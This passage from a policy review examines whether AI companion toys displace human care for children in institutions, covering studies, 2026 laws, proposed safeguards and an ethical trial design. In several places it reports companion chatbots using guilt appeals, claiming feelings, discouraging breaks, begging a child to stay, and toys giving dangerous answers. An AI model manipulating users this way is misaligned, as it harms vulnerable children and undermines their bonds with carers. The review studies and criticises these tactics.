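Parents said 29% fewer words with the electronic toys than with the traditional ones, and they responded to their infants less often. The same parents used all three sets of toys, so differences between families cannot explain the drop. This is good evidence that the electronic toys caused it, at least during 15-minute sessions in a small group of similar families. The experiment cannot show whether parents who talk less during one session make up for it later in the day.

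*Electronic Toys Decrease the Quantity and Lexical Diversity of Spoken Language* found that children with autism, and children of the same age without it, talked less when they played with electronic toys. The study suggests this was because the toys talked, sang and made animal noises so much that they interrupted the children and gave parents few chances to join in.

A chatbot toy should be better in this respect, because it is designed to wait for the child's answer. But the child then answers the toy, not the parent, and a parent may feel she is interrupting, especially if the toy handles other people as badly as Gabbo did. Repeating Sosa's experiment with a chatbot toy would be cheap and would show whether adults talk less around it too.

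A machine can also get adults to talk more if that is its purpose. *Social robots as conversational catalysts* describes robots that joined parents and children at home while they read together. Robots that took an active part improved the conversation between parent and child. A robot that switched strategies helped families who were not native English speakers, while one that kept to a fixed strategy helped native speakers. This subgroup difference needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it. Still, the results show that displacement depends partly on what a machine is for. The robots also needed a parent with time to read, which the staff on the ward seldom have.

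### Adults who look at their own devices

A device can also distract a carer from a child who never uses it. Some AI companions send transcripts or alerts to an adult's phone, which gives a carer another reason to look at it.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Marcelo Toledo-Vargas and colleagues combined 21 studies of parents' use of technology around children under five, with 14,900 participants from ten countries. Mad in America reports that more use was associated with lower cognitive abilities, weaker attachment, and more emotional and behavioural problems. Scimex's *Sorry parents, all that time on your phone may be bad* describes the effects as very small to small. Harp, who reviewed the meta-analysis for the medical site JournalFeed, notes that most of the studies did not measure how much use it takes to have an effect. These associations do not establish that parents' use of technology causes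 the problems, since a depressed parent may both use her phone more and find it harder to respond to her child.

Experiments give better evidence that phones themselves interfere, at least for a few minutes. *Maternal mobile phone use during mother-child interactions* randomly assigned mothers to interruptions by phone, interruptions by a person, or undisturbed play. Infants whose mothers were on the phone tried more often to share something with them, but the mothers were less likely to respond, and moments of shared attention were shorter. Interruptions by a person did not have the same effect, so the phone seems to have absorbed the mothers more than an ordinary distraction would. In *Just a second, mommy's here*, both kinds of interruption raised 10-month-olds' heart rates and made them more upset.

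Short experiments may exaggerate how much adults withdraw in daily life. Tel Aviv University's *Parent Smartphone Use Could Harm Child Development* reports an experiment in which mothers talked up to four times less while on their smartphones. But *Mothers speak less to infants during detected real‐world phone use* (Mikhelson, Luong and colleagues, 2024) found a drop of only 16% when it matched phone logs to a week of home recordings from 16 mothers and infants. For phone use of one to two minutes, the drop was 26%, according to HealthDay's *Could Mom's Smartphone Use Affect Baby's Language Development?* (2024). Mothers at home can choose when to pick up their phones and may wait until the baby is quiet, so the home figure is more realistic but less certain as a measure of the phone's effect.

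### Whether people with companions see less of others

No known study has followed children over months to see whether an AI companion changed how much they sought out other people. Studies of adults have had mixed results.

The best-designed of these studies, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. Random assignment and a comparison group without a chatbot make this good evidence about light use. But Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* reports that users of Character.AI's chatbots averaged 93 minutes a day in 2024, and a large effect of heavy use might not appear at ten minutes a day. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by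 Fang and colleagues, the assigned type of voice and conversation had no significant effect on how much people socialised, but that trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long study of Character.AI users, came closest to measuring displacement directly, by asking how much time people spent with others in person. It asked this only in the second survey, so it cannot show whether heavy use came before or after the lack of company. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being through reduced contact, which is too small to notice in one person. The most intensive users at the start were less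 likely to answer the second survey, so the study may have missed some of the worst cases, although the researchers tried to correct for this.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to find out whether social chatbot use came before loneliness or after it. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.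 They also measured how people felt, and people can become lonelier without seeing their friends less.

Studies disagree about whether AI companions reduce loneliness in people with little human contact, the group most like deprived children. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed older people in Guangzhou. Those who used AI for company were less lonely, and the difference was larger among those with fewer human connections. But the survey was done at a single point in time, so perhaps less lonely people were more willing to try an AI. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports a Stanford study of Character.AI users that suggests companions may reinforce loneliness in people with small social networks. Neither finding is a good basis for predicting how a toddler would respond.

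Practice with a companion might instead make it easier to approach people. De Freitas cites a longitudinal study in which people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on how they dealt with other people. This evidence is weak because people judged the effects themselves and weren't assigned to see the companion as humanlike. An older child in an institution might benefit from rehearsing how to ask another child to play, but she also needs other children who will agree to play with her.

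Displacement would be harder to measure in toddlers than in adults, who can report how they spent the week. If the girl on the ward calls for staff less often once she has the bear, she may be comfortable, or she may have given up on them. The infants whose mothers were on the phone tried harder to get a response, but they were used to getting one. Observing whether she turns to the bear or to a familiar carer when frightened would again be more informative than counting her calls.

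### Whether institutions employ fewer people

In a 2021 study of Japanese nursing homes, the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. They used regional differences in subsidies to separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes.

Care robots of this kind help monitor, lift and move residents, which leaves most of the conversation to people, whereas an AI companion could take over the conversation. Subsidies also covered part of the cost of the Japanese robots, while the director of a children's home with a fixed budget may have to choose between fifteen bears and some of a carer's hours. The nursing home results therefore show that a machine can support staff, but they don't show that an AI companion would do so in a children's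 home.

A small cut in staffing can cause a large loss of attention, because feeding and washing have to come first. Suppose a ward has 24 staff hours in a 12-hour day and routine work takes 18, leaving six for play and comfort. If the director buys companion bears and cuts four staff hours, only two of those six hours remain, so a one-sixth cut in staffing removes two-thirds of the time for play and comfort. If the director keeps all the staff and a machine takes over four hours of laundry and record-keeping, that time rises from six hours to ten. These figures are hypothetical, and they leave out the attention children get when carers talk to them during feeding.

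Maintaining fifteen bears also takes time. If charging, cleaning and reconnecting each one took two minutes a day, someone would spend half an hour a day on it.

Local politics may protect jobs better than children's time with staff. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues note that many institutions are in remote areas where work is scarce, and that people who depend on the jobs support keeping the institutions open. They would probably also resist staff cuts. But a device that makes an institution look modern and humane could help keep it open, and the child would then lose a possible family rather than a carer. In Bulgaria, an infant home cost an estimated €14,837 per child per year, compared with €1,907 for foster care, so the money spent on keeping such a home open could support far more children in families.

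### The same device in two institutions

Van IJzendoorn and colleagues cite video observations from an institution in India with one caregiver for every six children by day and one for every eight at night. The children spent an average of 6% of their waking time interacting with caregivers, or about 43 minutes in a 12-hour day, and 15% in meaningful activity such as play.

Suppose each child gets a device and uses it for two hours a day, and that each minute with it does 5% as much good as a minute with a caregiver. In one institution, the device fills only empty hours. In another, staff see that the children are busy and cut their 43 minutes of daily contact by a quarter, or about 11 minutes. The 43-minute figure comes from observation, and the others are assumptions.

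| Minutes per day | No device | Device fills empty hours | Staff cut contact by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with caregivers | 43 | 43 | 32 |
| Value of the device, in caregiver minutes | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 43 | 49 | 38 |

The same device helps the children in one institution and harms those in the other. The better case is possible because children who spend 15% of a 12-hour day in meaningful activity have about ten hours left to fill. The worse case is also plausible, because a loss of a quarter is slightly more than the 21% loss of conversational turns that the Australian estimates imply for nearly three hours of screen time. Those children, however, were at home with their parents.

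Two hours with the device make up for 10.8 lost minutes with a caregiver if each minute of use benefits the child at least 9% as much as a minute with the caregiver (10.8/120). A good storytelling device might meet that threshold for a four-year-old's vocabulary. Its value for attachment could be zero, in which case any loss of human contact leaves the child worse off. Vocabulary and attachment therefore need separate estimates, because the same child could learn words while losing some of her chance to form a bond.

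### Why a deprived child may lose more

When a device displaces the same number of minutes of care, a deprived child loses a larger share. If a device reduced care by 11 minutes a day, a child who gets five hours of daily attention from her family would lose less than 4% of it, while the deprived child in the example would lose a quarter. Staff can't skip feeding and washing, so the lost minutes would probably come from play and comfort, the parts of care she gets least of.

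Each lost minute may also do more harm to a child who gets little care, since a carer who spends less time with her has fewer chances to notice a fever or learn what calms her. This is plausible but untested. The Australian estimate of how talk affects language assumes that every turn has the same value, so it can't show whether turns matter more to children who have few. For some outcomes, each lost minute may instead do less harm. If 43 minutes spread over many staff is already too little for a child to form an attachment, losing 11 of them may not make her attachments much worse, though losing them with the one carer she prefers could matter far more.

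Averages can also hide the loss, because when a bear quietens one child, the staff may go to another who is still crying. Suppose five of the fifteen toddlers on the ward have bears, and each loses 11 minutes of contact a day, a quarter of what they had before. If the staff spend that time with the other ten, who gain about five minutes each, average contact on the ward stays the same.

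## Safeguards and what supports each of them

New laws on AI companions mostly regulate manufacturers, which decide what a toy such as a talking bear says to a child. But the best evidence about deprived children supports rules for institutions, whose directors decide whether anyone still comes when a child cries.

### Laws and guidance in December 2026

California has the most detailed rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the state's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025, requires platforms to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Platforms must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit material.

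California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two stricter laws on 10 September 2026. One bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 until January 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The other, Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots in general, and its main duties start on 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Even OpenAI supported Adam's Law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

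Both laws seem to have gaps. The toy law, as worded, covers making, selling and exchanging, so a donor could still buy talking bears in another state and give them to a children's home. Adam's Law deletes the 2025 law's special duties towards minors. Most Californian laws take effect in the January after signing, so those duties may lapse six months before their replacements begin.

Adam's Law treats a legal guardian as a parent. For a child in state care, the guardian may be an official who rarely sees her, while the foster parent who cares for her every day often isn't her legal guardian and may be unable to receive alerts. But the law sensibly keeps the strictest settings on if nobody links a parent's account.

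No federal law on AI companions or AI toys appears to have passed. The GUARD Act would ban companions for all minors, and Senator Hawley's office reports that it passed committee unanimously in April (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). A Senate bill on AI toys has also cleared committee, according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026), but it would require only a study and a joint action plan (U.S. Senate, *Children’s Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026*, 2026). In the House, a bill from Congressman Blake Moore would ban chatbots in toys outright (Congressman Blake Moore's office, *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, 2026).

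The House passed a wider online safety package in June by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*), but the two chambers had not agreed by October (Roll Call, 2026, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*). In mid-November, senators were trying to attach a measure on child sexual exploitation to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*), though that measure does not regulate companions.

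The European Union's Toy Safety Regulation came into force in January 2026, but toys on sale will not have to comply until August 2030. Manufacturers of digital toys will then have to consider risks to children's mental health in their safety assessments. This duty is the same whoever the child's guardian is.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final rules may differ. Under the draft, a provider needs a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. When a Chinese child has no relative able to act as guardian, the civil affairs authorities usually take that role. They also run children's welfare institutions, so the same authority might both buy the companion and consent to its use.

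The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, requires states to give special protection to children without families, set standards for the number and suitability of staff in institutions, and regularly review each child's placement. The non-binding UN Guidelines for the Alternative Care of Children add that children under three should live in families, with narrow exceptions, and that residential homes should have enough staff for a child to bond with a particular carer. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, also non-binding, recommends that governments and companies protect children's safety, privacy and development, but it contains no specific rule about companions for the director of a children's home to follow.

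The table compares nine safeguards with the rules closest to them.

| Safeguard | Strength of the evidence | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never the sole or main carer | Strong for young children | UN Convention and Guidelines, which require human care but do not mention companions |
| No delay to family placement and no cut in staff | Strong that delay harms infants, untested whether companions cause it | UN Convention, on staffing standards and placement reviews |
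| Stricter limits for the youngest | Moderate | UN Guidelines on family care under three; California's toy ban, which is the same at every age under 16 |
| A named adult who shares the use and receives alerts | Weak for shared use, weaker for alerts | Adam's Law, for suicide and self-harm only |
| No claims to feelings or needs, and no guilt appeals | Moderate for guilt appeals, weak for other claims | Adam's Law |
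| Encouragement towards people | Weak | Adam's Law, in part; China's draft |
| Notice and a planned ending | Moderate for adults, anecdotal for children | China's draft, on notice |
| Privacy | Mainly a matter of rights | UN Convention; Adam's Law |
| Independent testing for psychological safety | Strong that toys need it, but no validated test exists | Adam's Law, for large companies; the EU regulation covers manufacturers' own assessments |

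### Protecting the care a child already has

The rule that a companion should never be a child's sole or main carer has the strongest support. The evidence comes from the studies of Romanian adoptees, the Bucharest trial and the experiments with artificial mothers, although nobody has tested a companion in that role.

Some parents may already be tempted to ignore such a rule. Sharkey and Sharkey quote online reviews, which they could not verify, of a simple Hello Kitty robot that could chat and call children by name. One mother wrote that it kept her 18-month-old occupied "for hours on end". Other commenters criticised the mothers harshly. Sharkey and Sharkey also warn against automating washing, dressing and feeding, because these routines help a child bond with her carer.

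Institutions need a definition of "main carer" that an inspector can check. The simplest is that a companion never counts towards the required number of staff, however many hours a child spends with it.

It is less certain that buying companions would delay family placements or lead to staff cuts. Japanese nursing homes that bought robots took on more care workers, but those robots did different work from companions. The case for a guarantee is that it would place almost no burden on an honest director, while a delay could do an infant great harm. Before the first companion arrives, the home could record its paid care hours and each child's placement plan, then report any change to an outside body. Officials could also ask at each placement review whether the companion has made anyone less active in finding the child a family.

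### Stricter limits for the youngest children

In most of the laboratory studies, infants learned little from people on screens, and waiting for a family seems most harmful at that age. A toddler therefore has little to gain from a companion's conversation, and if it displaces people, she stands to lose more than an older child would. Soft toys and recorded lullabies can provide some of the same comfort without appearing to understand her.

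A cautious institution might give no AI companion to a child under three, allow use only with an adult until about six, and permit some private use after that. These ages are a judgement, since the evidence doesn't establish exact cutoffs and comes from studies of other devices and mostly of other children. A good trial could justify changing them.

Time limits have even less evidence behind them. Adam's Law sets default limits of one hour per continuous session and two hours a day, but no experiment has shown that two hours is safe. In the Indian institution where children had about 43 minutes of contact with caregivers a day, a child who used the full two hours would spend nearly three times as long with the chatbot as with caregivers. An institution could instead limit a child's time with a companion to some fraction of her time with people, although measuring this would take work.

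### A named adult and useful alerts

The University of Cambridge report on AI toys advises parents to play with the child and the toy together and to keep the toy in shared family spaces. The best evidence for this comes from small studies in which robots helped parents and children read or cope with pain together. In an institution, the adult should be a particular person the child knows, with time set aside for playing together.

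Alerts to adults are harder to get right, because too few can leave a child in danger and too many can destroy her trust. In interviews by Yu and colleagues, specialists in developmental psychology generally wanted a companion to alert adults only in a crisis, while parents wanted warnings about more subjects, such as drugs, bullying and sex.

Too many alerts can also overwhelm staff. Suppose fifteen children each have three conversations a day, or about 16,400 a year in total, and ten of those 16,400 involve a crisis. A detector that catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations would produce nine true alerts and about 164 false ones. Only about one alert in nineteen would be real, and a tired carer might stop checking them.

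If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, Adam's Law requires the operator to either notify a linked parent or give the child quick access to a crisis line. That could save a teenager's life, but the girl on the ward can't use a crisis line, and the requirement doesn't cover a fever. For young children, the companion should alert whoever is on shift, as the Hangzhou monitoring system does, and then alert a second person if nobody responds.

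### Claims to feelings and guilt appeals

The evidence against guilt appeals, including the audit of companion platforms that De Freitas describes, comes mostly from adults, and nobody has tested how guilt appeals affect deprived children. Since a guilt appeal has no obvious benefit for the child, weak evidence of harm is enough reason to ban it.

Adam's Law bars many of these tactics. From July 2027, companies that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

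- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child must return often;
- asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

The EU's AI Act also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm.

Telling a young child that the bear has no feelings may not make much difference. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a study in which about two-thirds of preschoolers attributed mental states to the robot dog AIBO, and a similar share did so for a stuffed dog. Children may say such things as part of a game. The Californian rule could also forbid a harmless game. Huggy, the toy spaniel for children exposed to war, was supposed to be sad, and a talking version that said it was sad would probably break the rule.

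A companion barred from making false claims can still be warm. De Freitas recommends keeping consistent availability and empathic responses while removing simulated distress and abrupt changes. He suggests that auditors ask whether a feature makes users seek comfort or feel responsible for the machine, and whether it supports them or stops them from leaving. An auditor could then approve a bear that says goodnight warmly and reject one that begs the child to stay.

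### Encouragement towards people

A companion can remind a child to tell a trusted adult that she is frightened, suggest a game with another child, or pass a message to a parent. No trial has shown that this improves a deprived child's relationships. China's draft forbids providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact. Adam's Law forbids chatbots from discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about health or safety concerns, but it doesn't require them to encourage her to do so.

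This safeguard depends on a carer being available. If the bear keeps telling the girl to call a carer and nobody comes, she may learn that calling is useless. It would be better if the bear notified the carer itself and the home recorded how long she waits. The director could also use records of long waits as evidence for hiring more staff.

### A planned ending

Adults can grieve when a company changes their companion, and some children were visibly distressed when the maker of Moxie closed. How often children suffer lasting harm is unknown. Planning for these losses is still worthwhile because most of it is cheap, and children in care have often lost several people already.

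Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment before a company substantially modifies a chatbot, but it doesn't require the company to warn the child. China's draft requires providers to handle the withdrawal of a service properly, for example by giving advance notice. Notice alone means little to a four-year-old, who needs a familiar adult to explain what is happening and stay with her afterwards.

An institution could refuse to buy a companion unless the contract guarantees several months' notice before the service ends and software that keeps the basic functions working offline. The child should be able to keep the toy after it can no longer talk, and to take it with her when she joins a family. If the new parents don't want an AI in the house, they and the staff can reduce its use gradually rather than remove it on the day she moves.

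### Privacy for children who cannot refuse

The Convention gives children a right to privacy, so the case for protecting it doesn't depend on proof that recordings damage attachment. A child in an institution is also less able to avoid a recording device than a child who can leave it in her bedroom.

Sharkey and Sharkey asked who may see a robot's recordings and whether a child may destroy them later in life. In their example, a child tells a robot that her parents abuse her, and the robot might have to report this to the authorities without telling the parents first. In an institution, the suspected abuser could be the staff member who reads the transcripts, so reports of abuse should go to a safeguarding officer outside the institution.

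The UN Guidelines recommend that children in care have access to someone they can confide in confidentially, and that the exceptions to confidentiality be explained to them. That person can judge what to repeat, whereas an AI companion usually follows a rule someone else wrote. Heavy monitoring may also fail to achieve its own aims. Yu and colleagues cite an analysis of children's reviews of parental control apps in which 76% of reviews gave one star, though children who dislike an app are more likely to review it.

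Adam's Law bans companies from selling children's personal information and restricts other uses. It also requires memory between conversations to be off by default. This protects privacy and may weaken the child's bond with the chatbot, but it means a ten-year-old must explain her family again each day. A local memory that she can inspect and erase might be better, provided the home's staff can't casually browse it.

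### Independent testing for psychological safety

Manufacturers' assurances are not enough, because adult testers and researchers have found so many bad replies to sad, frightened or affectionate children. The Cambridge researchers recommend safety marks on the packaging and want companies to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release. Maryland lawmakers have proposed requiring child safety assessments before sale (*Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act*, 2026). Senator Duckworth's office reports that the federal product safety agency told Congress it lacks explicit authority over mental or emotional harm.

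Adam's Law requires risk assessments from July 2027 and independent audits from 2029. Companies with revenue under $500 million, probably including most makers of AI toys, are exempt from the audits until 2032. The law also defines emotional harm by its effect on "a reasonable child". A child who has lost four carers may react badly to something that would not upset a reasonable child, so an assessor could follow the law and still overlook the harm to her.

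If testers tell a toy 300 times that they are hurt or frightened and it never responds badly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). Such tests also check only what the toy says. Researchers can learn whether it makes children more or less secure with people only by following children, so a safety mark should not imply that this effect is known.

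### The case against strict limits

The best objection to strict limits is that a lonely child may have nothing else, as some of the teenagers posting on Reddit described. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped keep them from taking their own lives. These are users' own accounts, so we don't know what would have happened without the app. Still, a law that removed such a companion overnight could do serious harm.

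Critics of the Californian toy ban also doubt that it will make children safer. Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, argues that the ban removes any reason for manufacturers to invest in safety, because it applies equally to careful and careless ones. It also doesn't cover chatbots on phones and tablets, which reach far more children than the toys do. And if no families are using the toys, researchers can't learn how a year of ordinary use affects children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards that don't cut children off from useful tools.

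Hinduja's main example is the teddy bear Kumma. After testers exposed its dangerous answers, its maker withdrew it, audited it and fixed the worst problems without a ban. But exposure didn't fix the Alilo bunny. Publicity works on companies that care about it, and staff at a children's home may not see news about toys.

The research objection is stronger. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Padilla's office, presents the ban as time to write safety standards, but the law doesn't exempt research or order any. Researchers could still study toys in other states or bring some into California, since the law doesn't ban possession. But making new toys for a Californian trial may be illegal.

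Parental controls have a different weakness for children in care, who may have no parent to use them. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to a federal bill built on such controls, but the families in that dispute do have a parent. A teenager in a group home may need permission from an agency that takes weeks to reply.

How much a child loses from a limit depends on age. A ban on chatbot toys takes little from a toddler, who can still have a plush rabbit. The GUARD Act's ban on companions for all minors could take away a 16-year-old's only private place to talk, and it is much harder to justify on current evidence. Older children should have access to companions that offer crisis support and don't appeal to guilt, and those who already depend on one should be able to stop gradually.

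Adults can also give deprived children alternatives to AI companions. A ministry that bans companions in institutions could pay for regular telephone calls with relatives or trained volunteers, which at least some research on loneliness supports. A ban without a replacement may protect children from a risky product without helping with the problem that made it attractive.

### Using AI to support caregivers

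AI could also help the adults. It might handle paperwork, remind a carer what calms a particular child, or coach a foster parent after a difficult evening. The child's relationship would then be with a person, so it would not end if the company closed.

The trial evidence on parenting chatbots is thin. In *AI-based chatbot micro-intervention for parents*, Entenberg, Mizrahi and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 170 parents of children aged 2 to 11 to a waiting list or a 15-minute chatbot lesson on praise. Parents engaged with the lesson, but a day later the two groups did not differ significantly in knowledge of praise, confidence or reports of their children's behaviour. The lesson may have been too short, and the chatbot predated today's much more capable models.

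More intensive coaching by people can help infants learn language. Ferjan Ramírez, Lytle and Kuhl (2020), in *Parent coaching increases conversational turns and advances infant language development*, randomly assigned 71 families to coaching or no coaching. Coaches met the parents when their infants were 6, 10 and 14 months old, and gave feedback based on recordings from home. At 18 months, children in the coached families had vocabularies of about 100 words, compared with about 60 for the others. Software can count conversational turns, but in this trial a human coach explained what to do about them, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot could coach equally well.

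AI coaching has helped adults in two related kinds of work:

- *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gave some of 900 tutors live suggestions from an AI model while they taught mathematics to 1,800 pupils. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and pupils of lower-rated tutors gained 9 points.
- Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations*, tested a system that suggested improvements to written replies by 300 volunteers on a mental health platform. Measured empathy rose by about 20%, and by about 39% among volunteers who found giving support difficult.

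In both experiments, less confident or less skilled helpers gained most, which is encouraging for homes with untrained staff. But comforting a crying toddler involves touch and timing, and a carer who stops to read advice on a phone may respond less to the child, so coaching would probably work better after a shift than during one.

A coach also can't give caregivers more time. Two people looking after fifteen toddlers can't comfort them all at once, even if they know exactly how to comfort each one. AI seems most likely to help where it takes over record-keeping and management agrees to let caregivers spend the saved hours with the children. No trial appears to have tested this in a children's home.

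### A trial that would be ethical

A first trial should involve children of about 7 to 12 rather than toddlers. Children of that age can say whether they want a companion, complain about it and stop using it. They can also hold a conversation with it, so the trial would be a fair test of whether it helps. Results from this age group would not show that companions are safe for infants, and researchers should move to younger children only if the older ones benefit and keep their human contact.

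Every child should keep at least the care she had before. The participating homes would commit in writing to maintaining their staff hours, and, as in Bucharest, the researchers would not interfere when a child could join a family. An independent guardian or advocate should consent on the child's behalf, rather than the home's director, who may want the free equipment. The child should also be free to refuse.

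The trial needs three groups: usual care, usual care with a companion, and usual care with the same money spent on caregiver hours. Comparing the last two would show whether the companions are worth buying. If fifteen companions cost €3,000 a year, including subscriptions and upkeep, and an extra hour of care costs €6, the same money would buy 500 hours of care, or about 38 minutes of individual attention a week for each of fifteen children.

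Researchers should randomise whole homes, because children share toys and staff may change how they treat everyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, a trial that randomised individual children would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.3², or 174 children in each. If homes have 15 children and differences between homes account for 5% of the variation, randomising homes multiplies this number by 1 + 14 × 0.05, or 1.7. Each group would then need about 296 children, or 20 homes, so a trial with three groups would need 60 homes. A pilot with six homes could find practical problems and very large harms, but couldn't show that a companion is safe.

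The main outcome of a trial should be children's security with their human caregivers. The Strange Situation is for infants, so researchers would need interviews or story tasks suited to the age group, scored by people who don't know which home a child lives in. They should also observe whom children approach when hurt, and measure contact with staff, friendships and friendliness to strangers. Vocabulary and loneliness can be secondary outcomes. If children learned more words but stopped going to their caregivers for comfort, the trial should not count as a success.

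An independent board should have stopping rules in place before the trial begins. It might suspend use of the companions if staff contact falls below the guaranteed level, if children seek comfort from adults clearly less often than in the other groups, or if a toy fails to pass on a report of abuse. If the companions had no effect, checking the data four times at the usual 5% threshold would still produce a false alarm in about 13% of trials. The board could reasonably accept this for signs of harm, because the children would lose a toy if the trial stopped by mistake but could lose care if it continued by mistake. It should require stronger evidence before stopping early to announce a benefit.

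Before any child receives a companion, the researchers should have the money and software to keep it running for a period after the trial's last assessment, even if the manufacturer closes. Children who want to could keep it for that period, while a carer they know helps them use it less. The researchers should assess the children again some months after the conversations end, because a companion that seemed harmless while it worked might still leave a child worse off when it stops.
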